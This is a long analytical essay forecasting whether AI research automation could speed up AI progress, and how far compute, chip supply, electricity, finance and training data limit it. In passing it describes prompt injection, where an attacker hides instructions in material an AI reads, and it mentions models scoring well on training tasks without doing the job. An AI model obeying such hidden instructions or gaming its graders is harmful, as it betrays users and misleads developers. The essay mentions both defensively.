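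Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland defend a large speed-up with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine three companies that each have ten million chip-years of compute in total, but very different amounts of time and talent:

| Company | Chips | Time available | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 500 million | 1 week | A fifth as many as the normal company, and less able |
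| Normal | 10 million | 1 year | Similar to those at today's leading companies |
| Automated | 200,000 | 50 years | 50 times as many as the normal company, all world-class |

They guess that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. The step from the normal company to the automated one is similar or larger, so they expect the automated company to progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and their best guess is 20 times.

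The comparison is a good challenge to the view that compute already determines the pace of research, since that view implies the slow company would do as well as the normal one. But the comparison's numbers come from intuition, and it can't rule out that the benefits of extra thinking start to run out somewhere above the present level.

### How could an experiment settle the question?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing estimates rest on much weaker data than most people realise. For example, researchers have often measured past effort by counting published papers, which leaves out unpublished work inside companies and ideas borrowed from other fields. Collecting more of the same data would not fix these problems.

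Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare what the teams achieve. This would be expensive with human researchers, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

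A company would learn very little from small changes. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. Research results vary so much that a difference of this size would be hard to detect. With ten times the labour, output would be 1.8 or 4.3 times the original level, a difference that a good experiment might detect.

One test suggests diminishing returns. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers compete. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found easy improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while further spending on people kept bringing gains. The spending on agents covered both running them and running their experiments, so the result doesn't show that a lack of compute held them back, and they may instead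 have run out of good ideas.

### Where did past efficiency gains come from?

Even if a company could run every experiment it wanted, its best ideas might need larger training runs. Forecasts of a software-only takeoff usually assume that a method that doubles efficiency in small models also doubles it in large ones.

Much of the evidence for rapid progress in software comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of models from the previous decade. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling price of using AI.

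In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They swapped parts of a small modern transformer, such as the optimiser, which adjusts the network during training, for older versions. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

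Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design without them, because some of the benefits overlapped. Published estimates for three improvements they didn't test added a factor of about ten. These were a design that uses only part of the network for each token, better training data, and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total gain for small models was therefore a factor of about 76, roughly 1/290 of the gain they were trying to explain.

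### An advantage that grows with scale

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the move to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. They trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage increased with compute. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the larger training runs typical of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

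By contrast, most later improvements to the transformer gave roughly the same percentage gain at every size tested. The exception was the change from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, which corrected the balance between model size and training data. Kaplan's advice was nearly right for small models but became more wasteful as models grew.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated what each change would be worth in a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

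| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers trained on Kaplan's advice | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000. Better data or many small inventions could explain the difference, or the extrapolation could be wrong.

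A long record of exponential progress in software could consist partly of growth in compute. Suppose developers invented nothing after the modern transformer and trained larger ones every year. Their models would appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs of the same compute, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, although their efficiency would not improve at all relative to earlier transformers.

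Companies with little compute would see much slower progress. In training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain over the decade. That is less than the 32-fold gain expected over ten years from Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance about every two years.

Scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise, because a method that does worse in a small test may still do better in a large training run. Josephson (2025) similarly reports, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the improvements that help most at large scale tend to take the most compute to find and validate. If so, limits on experiments and limits on scale would reinforce each other.

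### How far can small models be trusted?

The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Chinchilla. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimates for 2023 extend the trend across about a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimates. When the researchers made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers are much less certain.

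The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while few have looked for the best settings for large LSTMs. With equal effort, the gap might be smaller. Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own tests of training data, and they left out everything after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. The gain from reasoning has been estimated as equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, but nobody has established how much that gain depends on scale.

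The results are strong evidence that no single figure for past efficiency gains applies to every model. They are weaker evidence about the next invention, since an advance as large as the transformer could arrive while computing power was fixed. A company that already had large data centres would get most of the benefit immediately.

### What if compute stopped growing?

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model. If capability, C, depended only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (T), better software could always make up for a lack of chips. They consider this alternative:

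C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better methods. If T then rises to 1,000, capability reaches 1,000,000. This tenfold increase in compute brings a hundredfold gain because the company can now use its overhang of better methods. Under this model, automating research on a fixed number of chips would soon stop improving AI, even if the research kept finding better methods.

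Cunningham and colleagues don't think software progress has to slow if compute stops growing. Perhaps researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that get more from small training runs, and no way to test methods that needed more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, companies and their AI systems could focus their research on making better use of the compute they had, as some university groups already do.

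The small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models therefore don't show the limit of what determined research could achieve. The tiny networks that solve ARC-AGI puzzles suggest there may be room for improvement, but they work only on narrow tasks. Nobody has yet shown that a similar effort would produce a general system capable of AI research.

In the earlier ECI estimates, efficiency triples every year. Suppose that growth in compute accounts for part of that gain, raising efficiency by 63% a year, as in the comparison between transformers and LSTMs. New discoveries would then improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.84 a year. If compute stopped growing, only this second part would continue, and gaining another 50 ECI points would take about 13 years, compared with seven if efficiency kept tripling and three if compute also kept growing at its past rate. If AI made the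 search for new methods four times as fast, the 13 years would shrink to a little over three. Whether it could do that on a fixed number of chips depends on how much the search relies on experiments.

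## How long can the supply of computing power keep growing?

The supply of chips to AI companies is still growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

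Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while because companies train for longer and buy a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading companies will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

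AI companies also can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a popular Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the chips in operation. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the chip industry.

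### Why growth has to slow

Each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing power every year. Buying four times as much computing power as the year before therefore requires about 2.7 times the spending (4 ÷ 1.49). Epoch AI estimates that world spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027.

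| Annual growth in computing power bought | Annual growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | First year above $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times | $4.7 trillion | 2032 |
| 3 times | 2.0 times | $8.2 trillion | 2031 |
| 4 times | 2.7 times | $19 trillion | 2030 |
| 5 times | 3.4 times | $38 trillion | 2029 |

Ten trillion dollars is nearly a tenth of everything the world now produces in a year. Growth of three to five times a year can therefore last only a few more years unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

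The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If spending froze just after a year in which the stock had tripled, the stock would still double the next year and grow 1.7-fold the year after, because new chips keep improving. Growth would then settle towards 1.5-fold a year, ignoring chips that wear out.

Building times could slow growth before the money runs out. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next step must wait longer each time. By this estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars'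 worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

That slowdown hasn't shown up yet. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

### Memory and packaging

The most immediate shortages are of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists both as bottlenecks.

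Manufacturers can expand packaging fairly quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reported that TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, planned to more than double its packaging capacity within a year. Memory makers also increased supply quickly at first by switching production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. The same study cited an analyst firm's forecast that production of high-bandwidth memory would grow by 45% a year between 2023 and 2028. But once little ordinary production is left to switch, further growth needs new factories, so a memory shortage could last several years.

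### Electricity and sites

New electricity supplies often take longer to arrange than new chips. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (reported in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), about twice what they used in 2025.

Developers want to build much more. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that the same outlook found that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main markets, planned data centres would need more power than all customers there now use at peak times.

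Epoch AI's 2024 study found that transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and that new American power plants were waiting about five years for a grid connection. A gas or solar plant can take less than two years to build, so some data centre developers are generating their own power. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power at data centres by 2030.

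Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it runs, so the main problem is how long it takes to get. If the electricity available to AI data centres quadrupled between 2025 and 2030, and chips continued to do 28% more computation per watt each year, total computing power could grow about 14-fold over the five years. That is about 1.7-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2025.

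The limit may loosen later. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, storage and data centres, are waiting to connect to grids worldwide. In *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, the IEA estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from the IEA, says that today's investment in energy equipment and chip factories could allow faster growth after 2030.

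Local opposition can block a good site even when it has power. Amazon wanted up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement did not cover a fair share of grid costs. A company that loses a site may need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre elsewhere, or longer if the new site has no grid connection.

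Cancelled projects are a poor measure of lost computing power. Developers have announced more data centres than some grids can supply, so many would fail even if nobody opposed them. Cancellations would slow AI noticeably only if they left companies with chips and nowhere to put them.

### Borrowing

Finance is less of a constraint now, but it could tighten suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations. The largest cloud companies are covering a growing share of the cost by borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that their AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

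The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others, and notes that investors have repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded that finance was unlikely to limit the growth of computing power in the near term. Its main example is nearly $50 billion of debt raised for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover most losses on $30 billion of the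 debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this promise, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt.

The example also helps explain the Bank's concern. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Broadcom could lose sales and have to cover its customer's debts at the same time. Lenders might then withdraw from many projects at once. Existing chips would keep running, but the world's stock of chips would grow much more slowly until lending recovered.

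### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has held up

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked how large a training run would be technically possible by 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. It estimated a separate range for each limit:

| Limit | Largest possible training run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
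| Communication delays between and within chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would likely be possible. A run of that size would continue the growth in training computation of about fourfold a year. Electricity would probably be the first obstacle.

So far, the forecast looks reasonable. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times GPT-4's figure and almost exactly on the trend of fourfold growth a year. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take about threefold growth a year from there. But companies have disclosed little about their training compute since early 2025.

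Chip supply is ahead of the pace in the study, which estimated that factories would need to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030. Chipmakers sold about 13 million in 2025, and at the recent growth rate, annual sales would pass 100 million in 2028.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at 30% of its theoretical speed for 100 days, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

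Electricity is still the least certain part of the supply. Today's largest AI data centres use almost a gigawatt, while the study estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about six gigawatts. A company could spread the run across several sites but would have to secure power at each one. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still describes growth to 2030 as feasible and lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

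### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how many years such a slowdown could add. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's research equation, with compute for experiments as the only research input. After a period of steady growth:

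growth in time horizon = s × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

Here r is the return to research, and s is the percentage increase in time horizon when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. They estimated s at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8.

If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to it. The formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so going from fourfold to twofold growth counts as halving the rate. If compute grew half as fast in this sense, each further doubling of the time horizon would take twice as long.

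For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. They compared the resulting dates with a simple continuation of the time-horizon trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
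| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

The estimates assume that s stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models use similar methods but different amounts of compute. A single value of s fitted both families fairly well, although the gains seemed to shrink slightly at the highest levels of compute. When they allowed for shrinking gains, the estimated delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

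The forecast's dates are less useful now because time horizons have recently grown faster than the trend it started from. In that trend, they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, but lately they have grown about tenfold a year. If the best models had a 16-hour time horizon in May 2026 and continued at that pace, they would reach one month of work, about 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. A slowdown in 2028 would then be too late to delay that milestone, but it could still delay AI that completes projects lasting years.

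### Could AI make up for slower compute?

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded software progress driven by AI labour from their forecast. In an appendix, they added human researchers, giving labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With human researchers included, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%.

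AI could supply labour much faster than companies can hire people. Using the same figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep time horizons on their old path.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while chip capacity grew 2.6-fold. If chip capacity had only doubled and other improvements had stayed the same, agent capacity would have grown about 3.5-fold. If AI research labour grew at that rate, it would make up for a little over half of the slowdown, so a four-year delay might shrink to about two years. The benefit would be smaller if extra labour is a poor substitute for experiments, and larger if each new generation of AI is also better at research.

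In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but it also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The best models are now at or near that level.

### Slower feedback loops through chips

AI could also increase the supply of computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops that are slower than software research. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML, and the better chips run more capable AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and operate the factories, and eventually mine the raw materials.

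| Loop | Time for one turn | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | 1 to 2 years | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | 2 to 5 years | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy available on Earth |

Forethought's chances and limits are very rough estimates that don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. The times for the two chip loops are approximate. Forethought says factories need months to adopt a new chip technology and many more to produce a large stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years and a new factory takes four to five.

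The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns look better. In the past, each doubling of hardware research inputs (equipment as well as researchers) produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories and robots, as long as raw materials don't run short. If the robots also improved, each doubling would be faster than the last.

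Even so, these loops would start slowly. If the chip-design loop doubled chip performance every 18 months, a tenfold gain would take five years. If the production loop doubled output every three years, a tenfold gain would take ten. The computing power of newly sold chips now grows tenfold in about two and a half years, because companies keep spending more on them. Once that spending levelled off, the chip loops would at first replace only part of the lost growth.

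AI might shorten the time it takes to add computing power. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size usually take one to two years. Chip factories are harder to build faster, because some of their most important machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, neither better software nor better chip design is enough to make AI progress accelerate. AI then improves at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 while robots gradually take over chip production. Eventually the feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production together speed up progress, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

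## Could training data become the limit?

More chips help only if AI companies have something useful to train on, and they could run short in three ways. Pretraining needs text that people have written, and reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a grader can check. Many jobs, including parts of AI research, also depend on know-how that nobody has written down.

### When will public text run out?

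The best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), first predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. A revised version (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) moved the median date to 2028, after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be more useful than books and scientific papers, and that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance.

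The revised estimate starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, which contain about 510 trillion tokens. Good results require keeping only 10 to 40% of this text, but training on what remains more than once makes up for much of the loss. The effective supply is therefore about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would probably match the supply between 2026 and 2032.

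Datasets grew about as fast as expected at first. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) shows that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024 and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion in 2025. But two of the largest open models of 2026 used less. GLM-5 used 28.5 trillion, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 33 trillion, about a ninth of the estimated supply of 300 trillion. If datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from there, they would reach that supply around the end of 2028.

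The median date is therefore still plausible, although the leading American companies don't publish their figures. Growth may also have stalled because the remaining text isn't worth using. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that some leading researchers think the supply of high-quality text has already run out.

Running out of training data would not stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep enlarging models while the data stayed fixed, and gain as much as they would from a 100-fold increase in compute with plentiful data. At the past rate of fourfold a year, compute takes about three years to grow that much. After that, pretraining would plateau unless developers found other data or better methods.

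Hiring writers would do little to help. Ten million people typing all day, every day, would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Training on private messages and social media posts could postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously violate people's privacy.

### Can models learn more from the same text?

In earlier experiments, training a model on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training it on new text, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). After that, the benefit of repetition falls quickly.

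Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how far a developer with unlimited compute could get with only 200 million tokens of text. With the usual settings, models trained on the text too many times began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers prevented this by penalising large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that this combination needed about a fifth as much data as the usual method.

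If datasets keep growing at their historical rate, a fivefold saving would postpone the shortage by nearly two years. However, DeepSeek used about 165,000 times as much text as the experiments did. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found that the best results can take an impractical number of training steps, which have to run one after another. A company might therefore need less data but much more time for each training run.

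### When does synthetic data work?

Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI. It is almost unlimited, but a model trained only on another model's output can miss information that was in the original human text. Suppose one article in 10,000 mentions a certain rare disease. If a model writes 10,000 articles and mentions the disease at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a successor trained only on those articles would learn nothing about the disease. After several generations, the models' writing becomes more uniform and less realistic, which is called model collapse.

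Model collapse is a danger mainly when synthetic data replaces real data. Stanford HAI reports that researchers have avoided it by keeping real data in the training set. Mixing the two can make training 5 to 10 times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Models trained only on synthetic data have done well when they were small or had a narrow purpose.

Synthetic data works best when something other than the model can check it. An AI can write a million maths problems with solutions, and a company can keep only the solutions that a proof checker accepts. The checker supplies information that the model lacked. Ordinary prose has no such checker, so errors and clichés are harder to remove.

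Developers already use synthetic data heavily. It made up about 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee. Nvidia produced 2.1 trillion tokens by having a model rewrite web pages. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. This is compatible with training on synthetic data, because a developer can control the quality of text it generates itself. But Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human text in pretraining.

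### What does a reinforcement learning environment cost?

Reinforcement learning depends less on text and more on environments. An environment consists of a task, a virtual workplace where the AI can act, and a grader that scores the result.

Suppose a company wants to teach a model to book travel. Engineers build a copy of a booking website and fill it with invented hotels. Someone who knows the work writes hundreds of requests, and a program checks whether each booking has the right dates and stays within the budget. The developers then look for ways the model could get a high score without doing the job. They also adjust the difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score.

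Expert labour is a large part of the cost. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. As an illustration, if an expert at that rate needed 20 hours to write and test one task, 10,000 tasks would cost $30 million, a small sum for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on compute. The leading companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year.

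Finding the experts can be harder than paying them. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Building them requires people who are very good at such attacks. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article on the news site Transformer, McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." He warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop."

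Some fields are hard to produce training data for, even with enough experts. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but a drug trial may take years. If each round of learning takes six months to produce results, ten rounds take five years, however many copies of the AI work in parallel. In other fields, results arrive quickly but experts disagree about them. For example, experts can write a marking guide for research proposals, but a model may learn to satisfy the guide without proposing better research.

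### Work that nobody has recorded

The internet contains many finished research papers but far fewer records of how researchers chose a project, noticed a suspicious result or decided to give up. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that the lack of such records would slow an intelligence explosion. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he said, an AI company would need months of recordings, its first attempt to use them would fail, and it would have to learn how to train on this new kind of data. Reed thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

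Forethought is more optimistic about collecting the data. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. But McIntyre thinks such recordings are too unstructured for current training methods. Forethought's plan relies on AI first discovering a way to learn as efficiently as people do.

Companies may also refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects many to agree if the AI trained on their data works only for them. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion. That seems optimistic, since it would require a better learning method and cooperation from many companies and their employees.

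AI companies can record AI research more easily than most other work, because they employ the researchers and own the computers the researchers use. They can also study each of a model's failures and ask their own staff to design a training task that addresses it. A shortage of records is therefore less of an obstacle to self-improvement than to automating the rest of the economy.

### Was past progress mostly better data?

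The importance of human data also depends on how much it contributed to past progress. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters often credit algorithms with progress that came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to larger datasets that teach the skills benchmarks measure. Millidge says his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data, using the same compute.

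*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Upgrading both made it about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

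Gundlach and colleagues had instead credited most of the gain in compute efficiency to the transformer and Chinchilla's scaling law. But they measured how well models predicted text, while Millidge was writing about useful tasks. Fogelson, a co-author of their study, has stressed this difference and said the study doesn't explain improvements in capability more broadly. Data chosen to teach mathematics might greatly improve a model's maths without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

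Both experiments used small models, so neither settles what happened at the leading companies. Large models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that both better data and methods that work best at scale were important.

If Millidge is right, past progress may be a poor guide to a takeoff. Most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same collection of web pages, and selecting better from a fixed collection can help only so much. But Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could quickly try many ways of selecting data and keep whichever worked best.

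### Would a data shortage stop AI from accelerating?

Reed and Forethought agree that a lack of data could delay the full automation of AI research, but they disagree about what would happen afterwards. Reed expects new paradigms, such as a replacement for the transformer, to be especially hard for automated researchers to find. Forethought expects new paradigms to keep appearing, but somewhat more slowly.

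Forethought argues that a software explosion doesn't need ever more data, because better software gets the same ability from less data and researchers can reuse a dataset in many experiments. But data quality would still matter. Companies now improve it partly by copying human experts. Once AI surpasses those experts, it has to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer.

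New paradigms would also require new training data. AI learned about transformers from millions of articles, discussions and programs. When it invents a replacement, only a few papers will describe it, which won't be enough for a system that needs many examples to learn. The AI might match people at research on transformers but fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write a large and varied set of examples for its successor, but that takes extra time and compute, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

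Forethought's argument depends on every later paradigm also starting without a body of human writing, so that the lack of data slows each step by about the same proportion. Suppose that AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of data makes each step take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months. The second step is still four times as fast as the first.

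This works if the tax is a constant percentage. In Jones's equation, such a tax lowers δ, which sets the overall pace, and leaves the exponents that determine acceleration unchanged. A fixed delay would instead act like Ord's minimum generation time, and the acceleration would fade. The table extends Forethought's example by two steps, assuming that each would take a quarter as long as the last without the tax:

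| Step | No tax | 50% longer | Two months longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human level to somewhat superhuman | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Somewhat superhuman to superintelligence | 1 month | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Next step | 0.25 months | 0.38 months | 2.25 months |
| Following step | 0.06 months | 0.09 months | 2.06 months |

A fixed delay could arise if every paradigm needed new data from human experts or slow real-world tests.

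The tax could also grow as AI's inventions moved further from anything people had written about. It would have to grow very quickly to cancel the fourfold speed-up in Forethought's example. But if each doubling of efficiency took 0.87 times as long as the last, as in one of the earlier cases, a tax that made each successive doubling another 15% harder would stop the acceleration.

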